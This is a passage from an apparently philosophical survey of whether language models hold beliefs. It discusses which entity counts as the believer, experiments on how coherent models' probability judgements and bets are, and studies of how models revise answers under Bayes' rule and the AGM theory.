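The distinction between roles and personas also helps to tell belief from pretence. Beckmann and Butlin report a study in which models played historical figures, such as Darwin, convincingly, but their internal representations of what is true changed little. Shifts to the malicious persona changed those representations more. A model that plays an astronomer of 1500 but still internally marks "the sun goes round the earth" as false is probably pretending. If the internal marking changes with the character, there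 is a better case that the character believes the claim.

If the character is the believer, it could be the character within one conversation or the character wherever it appears. In the first case, a chatbot that drifts from assistant to Aura has not changed its mind about being conscious, because one believer has replaced another. Oddly, Aura would then start with access to everything the assistant had worked out. Most people would still say that Phineas Gage was the same man with a new personality after an iron rod went through his brain in 1848, although his friends said that he was "no longer Gage".

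If Aura is instead one believer in all its conversations, then, as in the example of Maria and Tom, two users might tell it inconsistent things about a recent event, and it would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because she has had different experiences. The comparison only partly helps, because a person's later belief usually replaces her earlier one, while nothing Aura learns from one user will ever correct what it believes in its conversation with the other. We would have to judge its coherence one conversation at a time, which removes much of the difference between this view and the view that conversations are the believers.

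In another of their small experiments, the assistant persona seemed to be active only while the model wrote its replies, and not while it read the user's messages. This raises a problem for revision, because most of the evidence arrives in the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the persona persists in the meantime because the model is poised to return to it. That seems reasonable, since people keep their beliefs while they sleep, though they don't usually take in evidence then.

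### The whole system

Maria's chatbot may also keep notes between conversations. If it stores "museum closed for repairs", it can warn her next week without seeing the report again. The opinion outlasts the conversation, so neither the weights nor the conversation alone explains what the chatbot tells her.

Philosophers have mostly left aside systems with tools and memory between conversations. Shanahan excludes both from his 2025 discussion. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he distinguished models from the systems in which they are embedded, and warned that words like "believes" make those systems seem more human than they are.

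*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that a chatbot's apparent life story may be put together afresh each time from old conversation logs, profile fields and the developer's instructions. As the paper puts it, "A persona can persist because infrastructure remembers it". This is a good objection to the view that the bare model is what remembers Maria. It is a weaker objection to the view that the whole system remembers her, because the system includes the infrastructure.

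Treating the whole system as the believer has difficulties too. If an engineer deleted the note about the museum, the system would go back to saying that the museum was open without having received any evidence, so it would have lost a belief rather than revised one. It is also hard to say where the system stops. If its beliefs included every web page it can search, it would believe almost every contradiction anyone has published. We would need a reason to count the note but not the web, perhaps that the system relies on its notes without checking them.

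### Choosing a believer

Asking the model what it is would not settle which of these holds the belief. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models to take "I" to refer to their weights, a single instance, their whole model family, a goal or a preference. A model's statement about what it is may therefore mostly reflect its training. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's self, and Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single clearly correct answer.

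The choice of believer can depend on what we want to know. A developer who wants to know what the next million users will hear about the museum should ask about the weights, while Maria should ask about her own conversation. But an argument has to keep the same believer throughout. Anyone who cites Maria's conversation as a case of belief revision has to judge coherence within conversations too, and can't count Tom's answer as a contradiction. A critic who does count it is treating the model as the believer, and should look for changes of mind in its weights.

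## How coherent are the answers and choices of current models?

Early attempts to find coherent beliefs in language models mostly failed. One approach used probes, including the early one that failed on negated sentences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) built similar probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B. These correctly classified about 81% to 83% of plain statements of scientific fact, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then made the test easier by training new probes on the positive version of every statement, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Even these probes correctly classified only about 53% to 60% of the negated facts.

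Burns and colleagues had proposed a different kind of probe, which looks for coherence and doesn't need to be told which statements are true. It gives a number to each sentence in a pair such as "The earth is flat" ($p_+$) and "The earth is not flat" ($p_-$), and training reduces this penalty:

$$(1 - p_+ - p_-)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The left-hand term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, and the right-hand term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B, the penalty fell almost to zero, but the probes were right only 50% to 57% of the time (the method can't score below 50%). One probe had only learned to detect negation. It gave positive sentences an average of 0.99 and negated sentences an average of 0.01, whichever was true, so its numbers were almost perfectly coherent.

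Another approach was to ask models for probabilities directly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, put questions about 24 pairs of events to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of LLaMA 2. One pair was rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked about each event and each combination separately, then put the answers into sums that should come to zero, such as

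$$P(\text{rain}) + P(\text{cold without rain}) - P(\text{rain or cold}) = 0$$

The models' sums often differed from zero, in the same pattern as people's. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms were close to zero, while those with more added terms were too high. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that these incoherent answers may come from coherent credences. Suppose a model has credences of 0.3 in rain, 0.2 in cold without rain, and 0.5 in rain or cold, which are coherent. If it moves each number a fifth of the way towards 0.5 before reporting it, it will answer 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two answers should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.10 too high. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce the same pattern in a more extreme form, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of coherent credences.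 A better test would collect many answers about the same thing and check whether a single credence can explain them all.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder built such a test with 500 cases in each of the three domains from their branching experiments: kidney disease, Werewolf and survey experiments. For kidney disease, the model reads a short patient profile, such as one describing a 70-year-old man with no known hypertension or diabetes. For Werewolf, it reads the transcript of a game as one player would see it. For survey experiments, it reads a description of two versions of an experiment.

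Each case came with 16 prompts. The three about likelihood asked for a number, a point on a five-point scale and a choice between ranges. Of the 13 that called for a decision, one simply asked whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 presented four decisions in three ways each:

| Screen if the probability of disease is at least | Bet that the patient has the disease | Cost of missing a sick patient |
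|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | win 2 points or lose 1 | 2 times that of a needless screening |
| 20% | win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times that of a needless screening |
| 10% | win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times that of a needless screening |
| 5% | win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times that of a needless screening |

The choices within each row are equivalent for anyone who cares only about the average result. For example, a bet that wins 9 points with probability *p* and otherwise loses 1 is worth taking if 9*p* is more than 1 − *p*, or *p* is above 10%. A model with a credence of 15% that the patient is ill should therefore say yes to everything in the bottom two rows and no to everything in the top two.

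Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has one hidden number *z* for each case, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief. The higher *z* is, the more likely the model is to say yes:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

This is an S-shaped curve, with α setting its position and β its steepness. They fit one curve for each decision prompt, using about 80% of the cases. In the remaining cases, they infer *z* from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others. For example, they predict all 13 decisions from the three answers about likelihood, or the reverse. The curve's simplicity matters because a single number could in principle encode any set of 16 answers. If they allowed any rule for getting from the number to the answers, we would learn little from accurate predictions.

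Two measures show how accurate the predictions are. Concordance is the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order. If the model screens one patient and not another, the first should have the higher predicted chance of screening. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. R² measures how much the predictions reduce the total squared error, as a proportion of the error from always predicting the average. Suppose a model screens two patients out of four, and the predicted chances were 0.8 and 0.7 for those two and 0.3 and 0.2 for the others. Concordance is 1, because both screened patients had higher predicted chances than the other two. The squared errors add up to 0.26, compared with 1.00 for always predicting the average of 0.5, so R² is 0.74.

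Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R² about 60% to 90%. Scores broadly rose with general capability, and weaker models did much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, hardly changed the predictions, so one number captured most of what could be predicted. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which a model gave usable answers to all 16 prompts. This removed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases, but less than 1% of the cases for either GPT-5.6 model in any domain.

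A curve fitted to a particular prompt might only capture the model's habits with that prompt, so Smolin and Wilder also tried to predict answers to kinds of prompt they had not used in fitting. They used one curve for all the prompts, based on how far *z* was above or below the threshold that the instructions implied. They fitted it to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, or did both at once. For the best models, concordance was still close to 1 on these yes-or-no decisions, and R² was roughly 60% to 80%. Data from games and surveys helped predict decisions about kidney patients. These predictions are much more informative than those we get by attributing beliefs to Dennett's lectern, which only tell us what we already knew it would do. For weaker models, predictions were much worse than on the kinds of prompt used in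 fitting.

For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers. This partly answers Keeling and Street's worry that no one way of measuring a model's credence is privileged, since an observer can prefer the measure that predicts best. The probability here is the one in the model's answer, not one calculated from token probabilities with Hofweber and colleagues' formula. Weaker models also often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form, while the strongest models showed little of this difference.

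### Betting against one's own forecast

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. The researchers tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first measured each model's confidence in an outcome. In a separate prompt, they told the model the market's probability, gave it an imaginary $100 and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

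One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, which the market put at 45.4%. A model with a credence of 0.554 should bet on yes. If it values each extra dollar less as it gets richer, in the particular way that economists call logarithmic utility, the amount it should bet is

$$\frac{0.554 - 0.454}{1 - 0.454} \times \$100 \approx \$18$$

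Each model bet on the side that its measured confidence favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models often bet on the other side in a majority of cases. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the ideal than betting nothing would have been. The stronger models were clearly able to bet well, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly when the market gave the wrong odds on a fair coin.

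The bets were also consistent with one another. The models mostly chose the same side whether Pal and colleagues asked for linear or logarithmic utility, with a correlation of around 90%. Something fairly stable seems to have guided the bets, but it wasn't the confidence that the researchers had measured. The market price can't easily explain this mismatch. A model might reasonably treat the price as evidence and move its credence towards it, but a model that moved only part of the way from 0.554 to 0.454 would still bet on yes. Random variation could reverse a bet when the model's credence was close to the market's, but Pal and colleagues also found models betting against outcomes in which they had high confidence.

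In another experiment, Pal and colleagues gave the models 400 trivia questions and a search tool, and told them to search only if unsure. A consistent model would search more often when it was less confident. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if searches become steadily rarer as confidence rises and 0 if the two are unrelated. Most correlations were positive but moderate. Mistral's searches had almost no relation to its stated confidence, and Llama's had almost none to the confidence calculated from its token probabilities.

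Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. When a well-calibrated model calls claims 70% likely, about 70% of them are true. Across all the experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance but only 0.17 with calibration. These figures are rough because they come from only seven models.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap between models' stated confidence and their decisions about whether to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only if it is at least 90% confident. The models' stated confidence helped predict when they were wrong, but they kept answering even when the penalties were high. Using their stated confidence to decide when to answer would have improved their scores.

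Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably partly right. Their methods may have failed to measure the confidence the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. Smolin and Wilder's results for GPT-5.6 suggest the gap is smaller in newer models, at least when all the prompts contain the same information about the case.

The two studies also apply different standards. Pal and colleagues compare a model's bets with the best possible bets given its confidence, while in Smolin and Wilder's main test an observer first learns how the model tends to decide. A model might accept a bet only when its credence is above 0.30, although the payoffs make the bet worthwhile above 0.10. It would then wrongly decline the bet for a patient it thinks is 20% likely to be ill, and Pal and colleagues would count this as inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder's observer,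 having learned the model's threshold, could predict its choices perfectly. Such a model has a usable degree of belief but doesn't follow its instructions well.

### Do the numbers obey the rules of probability?

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether models' credences follow three rules of probability. Credences in a complete set of alternatives should add up to 1. A claim should never get a higher credence than a weaker claim that follows from it, so rain on Monday can't be more likely than rain on some day this week. Two descriptions of the same event should get the same credence. The models often broke all three rules when the questions came in separate conversations, but the stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation.

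Within a conversation, a model's earlier answers are part of its input. If it has already put the chance of rain at 70%, it can subtract to get 30% for no rain. In separate conversations, it has to arrive at the two numbers independently. Making a new answer fit an old one is a way of respecting the connection between them, and people also keep their opinions coherent partly by remembering what they have said. This counts against the objection that subtraction is only bookkeeping and not a sign of coherent belief. The result mostly helps those who think that each conversation is a separate believer, because the believers they propose are more coherent than the model as a whole.

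In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's credences before and after it sees evidence fit together. Under Bayes' rule, the later credence depends on the earlier one and on how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. They called a model's deviation from this rule the information processing gap, and measured it for several ways of taking evidence into account. Some produced almost exactly the credences that Bayes' rule requires, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often led to better results on the tasks for which the models needed the credences.

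An invented example shows how this can happen. A model gives a patient a 10% chance of being ill and thinks a certain test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people. If the test is positive, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.30} = 0.25$$

But suppose the test is actually positive for only 5% of healthy people. The right answer is then about 0.67, and a model that answered 0.60 would be much closer to it, even though that answer contradicts its own figures. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the models' assumptions about probabilities are partly wrong.

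A model that makes its credences coherent by calculating from its own mistaken figures may end up further from the truth than before. This is compatible with the accuracy argument for coherence, which says only that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth.

### What happens as a conversation grows?

A model may change its answer because it is guessing, which makes its consistency hard to measure. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process*, avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. Whichever option the model chooses, they can check whether it still holds the same belief later in the conversation.

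Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on computer code and mathematical text did, but it also led to more logical failures. They infer that a model's beliefs can be consistent even when its text looks inconsistent, and vice versa. Smolin and Wilder ranked models by general capability, which depends on training as well as size, so their finding need not conflict with this one about size.

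Consistency is especially difficult when a model has to remember something it has not written down. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model secretly chooses a number from a given set and answers questions from a player trying to guess it. A checker looks for contradictions, such as one answer implying that the number is below 5 and a later one implying that it is above 5. The models struggled to stay consistent, and in the study's riddle games their secret targets shifted from turn to turn.

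A person playing this game picks a number and remembers it. The model's number never appears in the transcript, so unless its activations somehow preserve the choice, it has to pick a number again each time it answers. Smolin and Wilder's kidney cases avoid this difficulty because every prompt includes the patient's profile, and the model can work out its opinion afresh. Their results therefore show that strong models reliably reach similar conclusions from the same information, but not that an opinion about the patient persists between answers. Interpretationists may not care about this difference, since the answers would be predictable either way. Representationalists might reply that the model stores general knowledge about kidney disease and uses it to form a new belief about each patient.

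A model's credence can also drift when the model has learned nothing new. *From Drift to Coherence* describes experiments in which a model answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence. With no new evidence, a coherent believer should not expect her credence to move in any particular direction, because if she knew it was about to rise, she should raise it now. The models broke this rule early in the sequence. Drift is a more serious problem than random variation because averaging many answers won't remove it.

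### Asserting what one does not believe

"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, because the speaker may not realise it is raining. But it is absurd to say, since telling someone that it is raining normally implies that you believe it. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues used it in *Assertion and Belief* to test 12 models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon, Gemma 4 and Claude families. The only Claude model was Haiku 5.5, and they note that larger proprietary models may behave differently.

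Zheng and colleagues asked models whether sentences made sense when a speaker called Robin said them. The models, like people, generally accepted ordinary sentences most often and outright contradictions least often, with Moore's sentences in between. The researchers then changed the situation so that Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adding that she didn't believe it. This is not absurd, because reading a sentence aloud does not imply believing it. On average, acceptance of Moore's sentences rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not, much more than for ordinary sentences. The models were therefore responding to how Robin was using the words as well as to the words themselves.

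The models' judgements were less coherent when Zheng and colleagues asked about speaking and listening separately. In some prompts, the researchers described Robin's evidence and beliefs and asked what she would say. In others, they gave her words and asked what her evidence and beliefs probably were. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true but still believes it is false, like a person who has read a glass walkway's safety report but can't believe it will hold her. Most models judged that Robin would not say one of Moore's sentences in this situation, but when told that she had said one, they considered this situation a likely explanation.

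Zheng and colleagues measured the mismatch by taking the situations in which a model had judged that Robin would not say the sentence, and counting how many it accepted as explanations when she did say it. The share was between 2% and 34% without reasoning, depending on the model family, and rose to between 27% and 58% with reasoning. Some of this could be charitable interpretation, because anyone who hears a strange sentence has to look for an explanation, even an unlikely one. But the models' written reasoning suggests that they were often recalling a rule about the paradox. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts.

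This experiment tests models' answers about assertion and belief in general, not whether their own assertions match their beliefs. The mismatch between their answers about speakers and their answers about listeners resembles David Lewis's fragmented beliefs about the streets of Princeton. A model can give sensible answers about each without reconciling them.

### When is an inconsistency only noise?

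Whether these results count against attributing beliefs depends partly on how strictly we apply the rules. Suppose we ask a model several times how likely rain is, and it answers 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72. When we ask about no rain, it answers 0.33, 0.30 and 0.27. Only one of the nine possible pairs adds up to exactly 1, but the averages do. It seems reasonable to say that the model has a credence of about 0.7 in rain and reports it imprecisely, as a person would. Someone who checked one pair at a time would still record frequent violations, while someone using Smolin and Wilder's method would find the answers easy to predict.

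Collecting more answers doesn't remove systematic errors, such as when a model says that rain is 70% likely but always bets as if it were 40% likely. An observer who knows about this habit can still predict the model's bets, but not from its stated credence alone. The hardest cases are choices that no stable habit or attitude to risk could explain, such as repeatedly accepting a bet on rain at a credence of 0.2 and declining the same bet at 0.4. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* looks for similar patterns in diagnosis problems, which would rule out any match between a model's reported probabilities and its choices.

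*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fully obey the rules of probability. It instead proposes two requirements for connecting belief and choice, and Smolin and Wilder adopted both. The model should become more willing to act on a claim as its belief in it rises, and its belief should include all the information about the outcome that it uses in deciding. Suppose a model gives many patients the same 10% chance of kidney disease, but the ones it chooses to screen turn out to be ill more often than the others. The model must then be using information in its decisions that the 10% leaves out. For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder found little such information, averaging less than 5% on a scale relative to how common the outcome was.

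### What good predictions leave open

A short computer program could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from a formula, report it and compare it with whatever threshold the prompt implied. It would score almost perfectly in the kidney domain, but few people would say that it believed the patient was ill. The same program could not handle a Werewolf transcript, so it matters that one method worked across three very different domains. Still, Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

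Like Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion, a good fit cannot distinguish belief from make-believe. If developers told a model to play a doctor who thinks kidney disease is very common, it might give high probabilities of the disease, recommend screening and accept bets, all perfectly consistent with one another. The hidden number would describe the doctor's opinion, and we would need other evidence, perhaps from inside the network, to learn whether the model shared it.

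Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts also all concern the same claim, whereas Davidson thought that a belief depends on its connections to many others. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tests some of these connections by asking about neighbouring facts as well as the original one. If the original fact is that Paris is the capital of France, the neighbouring questions might be which river runs through the French capital and which country the Louvre is in. The study treats correct answers to all of them as evidence that the model's belief is connected to others. A model that has only memorised one sentence can repeat it with complete confidence, but is more likely to get the neighbouring facts wrong.

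## Do models revise their answers correctly when given new evidence?

A person's opinions can be coherent both before and after she changes half of them for no reason. Smolin and Wilder compared answers that a model gave on the same information, so their results don't show whether it handles new information well. But Helton's revision requirement is about how a believer responds to new evidence. To judge how well models respond, we need a standard for the right change. Researchers mostly use Bayes' rule for credences and the AGM theory for plain beliefs.

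### Bayes' rule and the AGM theory

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A person's odds on a claim are her credence that it is true divided by her credence that it is false. When she gets new evidence, she should multiply her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the fraction in this formula:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence, if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence, if the claim is false})}$$

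Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.2 that the farmers' market has moved to Sundays, so her odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. She then sees a flyer for a Sunday market, and she thinks such a flyer is 12 times as likely if the market has moved as if it hasn't. Her odds should become 12 to 4, which is a credence of 0.75. A flyer that was equally likely either way should leave her credence at 0.2.

The AGM theory is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, without numerical degrees of confidence. When the person learns something new, they should accept it, stay consistent, and give up no more beliefs than they need to. For example, suppose a man believes that a museum is open today and that his train leaves at ten. If he then reads that the museum is closed, he should accept this and stop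 believing that it is open, but still believe that his train leaves at ten.

If he also believes that the café never opens without the museum, he has to give up either that rule or his belief that the café is open today, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Gärdenfors suggested keeping the more entrenched belief, meaning the one more useful for explanation and further inquiry, and that would usually be the general rule.

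The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the requirement to accept new information as the most controversial of the theory's six basic requirements for revising beliefs. A sensible person might find some statements too implausible to accept, and some later versions of the theory allow her to reject them.

The encyclopedia also describes two people who hold the same beliefs but revise them differently. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for steel and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's two beliefs are independent, while Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy because he thinks she will do so if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob no longer does. If we had asked them about the party and about Smith beforehand,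 they would have given the same answers. We can likewise learn something about a model's beliefs from its revisions that we can't learn from its current answers.

### Keeping what the evidence leaves alone

*AGM-Bench* (2026) applies the AGM theory to language models. Its authors gave seven leading models 2,400 artificial reasoning problems in which new information arrives, sometimes contradicting what the model has already accepted. The theory states its requirements as postulates, and the main findings concern four of them:

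| Postulate | What it requires | In the museum example | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Accept the new information | He believes the museum is closed | Mostly met it |
| Consistency | Avoid contradictions | He stops believing it is open | Mostly met it |
| Inclusion | Add only what follows from the old beliefs and the new information | He doesn't conclude that the museum is bankrupt | Regularly broke it |
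| Preservation | Keep unrelated beliefs | He still expects a train at ten | Regularly broke it |

The benchmark also covers Vacuity (new information that contradicts nothing is simply added) and Extensionality (logically equivalent sentences get the same response).

The good results on Success are hard to interpret, because a model that believed everything in the latest message would always meet this postulate but would judge evidence poorly. The failures on Preservation are more informative, though this requirement goes beyond the original theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original postulates would allow a man who learned that the museum was closed to forget everything else he believed. Logicians later added conditions to protect unrelated beliefs, and it seems reasonable to hold models to them, since an assistant that learns the museum is closed should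 still remember the train time.

A series of revisions was harder for the models than a single one. Someone who hears that a meeting is on Tuesday, and then that it is on Wednesday instead, should end up with the same beliefs as if he had heard only about Wednesday. This is one of several postulates for repeated revision that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997. The models often kept retracted information, and also dropped beliefs that the new information didn't affect. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models at single revisions but got worse faster over a series. Both date from early 2025, so this may not be true of current reasoning models.

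Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested what models do when a user withdraws a reason for an answer. In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority, so the correct answer is B. The user then withdraws B's priority and asks again. The correct answer is still B, who has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

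Ten open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, all answered the first question correctly. After one reason was withdrawn, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. They seem to have dropped conclusions that still held because one reason for them was gone. When they wrote a brief explanation before answering, the second figure rose to 74.5%.

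A more charitable possibility is that the models misjudged what the user wanted rather than what the evidence supported. A user who withdraws a reason and immediately repeats the question sounds as if she expects a different answer, and people pick up on such hints too. But Park and colleagues also told five of the models to judge independently, without assuming that the answer should change. This improved their accuracy on the cases where the answer should stay the same by only about 9 percentage points, so the hint is probably not the whole explanation.

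Small models can also make the opposite mistake and keep an answer they should change. *DeltaLogic* makes minimal edits to the premises of logic problems and checks whether the model's answer changes when it should. Qwen3-1.7B got 67% of the original problems right but only 47% of the edited ones, and it kept its old answer in 60% of the cases where the answer should have changed. These figures come from only 30 problems, but together with Park and colleagues' results, they suggest that weaker models don't consistently revise too much or too little, and that a test has to include both cases where the answer should change and cases where it shouldn't.

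*Belief Revision* (2024) was an early test of whether models revise their conclusions correctly when given new evidence. Its problems are based on how people withdraw conclusions when they learn more. Suppose we know that Tom will study in the library tonight if he has an exam tomorrow, and that he does have one. We expect to find him there. If we then learn that he will study there if the library is open, many of us become less sure, because it might be closed. The study scored models separately on revising conclusions and on keeping them. It tested about 30 models, up to GPT-4 Turbo, which are now far out of date, and they generally struggled to revise appropriately.

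Park and colleagues got large improvements from fine-tuning, but a model that had learned to handle withdrawn reasons in one kind of problem improved only a little on others. This looks more like several narrow skills than a general skill of weighing reasons. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) points out that in long conversations a model must also recognise and ignore irrelevant information.

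### Do credences move by the right amount?

A model can revise its credences in the right direction but by much too much or too little. In early work on this question, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained tiny networks on statements in an artificial language that put 200 objects in order, then on a statement that contradicted what the networks had learned. When the networks trained only on the new statement, their other credences became badly incoherent. When they also kept training on texts they had written themselves, they accepted the statement and gradually adjusted their other credences to fit, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Betz and Richardson concluded that these networks were "at most, noisy Bayesian agents". The networks learned by changing their weights, whereas a chatbot usually receives new evidence in its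 context.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested how base models respond to evidence in their context. In one example, a speaker is about to name a favourite author, who might be Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each name before and after this evidence, and separately the probability it assigned to the evidence after each name. Under Bayes' theorem, the model's own probabilities for the evidence determine how far its odds between the two names should move.

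Suppose a model starts with even odds and finds the remark about social observers four times as probable from someone who has named Austen. Its odds on Austen should rise to 4 to 1. If they rise only to 2 to 1, it has moved in the right direction but only half as far as it should have, measured in logarithms. Imran and colleagues compared the two movements across 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and earlier conversation, and called the correlation between them the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient:

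$$BCC = \text{corr}\big(\log \text{likelihood ratio},\ \text{change in log odds}\big)$$

The coefficient was positive for every model, and mostly higher for larger ones. A small GPT-2 model scored 0.48, and the largest Qwen 2.5 model in the study, with about 15 billion weights, scored 0.74. Across all the models, the correlation between the coefficient and the logarithm of the model's size was 0.906. The coefficient also rose with scores on four of six standard tests of ability. Larger and more capable base models therefore follow Bayes' rule more closely, at least up to this size.

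All the models moved too little in response to the evidence. For the largest Qwen 2.5 model, evidence that should have multiplied its odds by 16 typically multiplied them by only about 4. The coefficient doesn't reflect this, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation. Imran and colleagues don't know why the models moved too little, though it seems related to how low a probability the models assigned to the evidence sentences.

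These are also base models, which predict what some unspecified speaker will say next. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, such models have no beliefs, and the name "Austen" is only a likely continuation. The result still matters for chatbots, because developers build them from base models. It shows that training on text alone can produce a network that responds to evidence roughly in proportion to its strength.

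*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* compares the probabilities Llama 3.1 70B assigned to an opponent's poker hands with those from a program that applies Bayes' rule to the opponent's bets. The model's updates were three to six times too large and had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). It also gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the program gave them 66%.

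Imran and colleagues judged revisions by the model's own figures for how probable the evidence was, while the poker study judged them by a correct calculation. As in the medical test example, a model with mistaken figures could obey Bayes' rule and still do badly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which applies the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to games, makes the same point by describing the coefficient as a measure of self-consistency. Self-consistency matters more than accuracy for whether a model has beliefs at all, since a person with strange ideas about poker still has beliefs about her opponent's hand.

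By any standard, information that has nothing to do with a claim should not change a person's confidence in it. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave models science questions together with evidence that belonged to a different question. GPT-3.5's average confidence in its answers fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and GPT-4o's from 0.93 to 0.86. Evidence that supported the right answer did raise their confidence, as it should. GPT-4o's smaller drop suggests improvement, but both models are old, and two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

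### How much evidence is an answer worth?

In November 2026, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, looked for a difference like the one between Abe and Bob. They used a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible probability as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After seeing *k* heads in *n* tosses, her credence that the next toss will be heads should be

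$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

If she has seen one head in two tosses, her credence that the next toss will land heads should be 2/4, or 0.5. If she has seen 20 heads in 40 tosses, it should be 21/42, also 0.5. But if the next toss lands heads, her credence for the one after it should rise to 3/5, or 0.60, in the first case and only to 22/43, or about 0.51, in the second. The same answer can be based on very different amounts of evidence, and we can find out how much only by adding more evidence and seeing how far the answer moves.

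Li and colleagues call the current prediction the *content* of a belief. Its *weight* is the number of new observations it is worth. To measure the weight, they gave a model some tosses with a proportion π of heads, then *m* new tosses with a proportion κ of heads. They repeated this with different proportions and fitted a straight-line formula to the model's answers:

$$p_{\text{new}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

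Here *a* measures how much the answer still depends on the old tosses, *S* measures how much it depends on the new ones, and *c* is a constant. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, 64 old tosses and 16 new ones give *a* = 64/82 and *S* = 16/82. The old tosses count for four times as much as the new ones, so *w* is 16 × 4 = 64, the number of old tosses. If a model shades all the probabilities it reports towards 0.5, *a* and *S* shrink by the same factor, so *w* stays the same.

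The models received the same evidence in two forms. A record listed every toss in order, as a string of H's and T's, while a summary gave only the number of heads and tails. The order of the tosses is not evidence about the coin, so a model should give a record of 64 tosses and a summary of it the same weight. The researchers also asked about the coin in two ways, either by asking how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or by asking for the probability of heads on the next toss. The choice of question should make no difference either.

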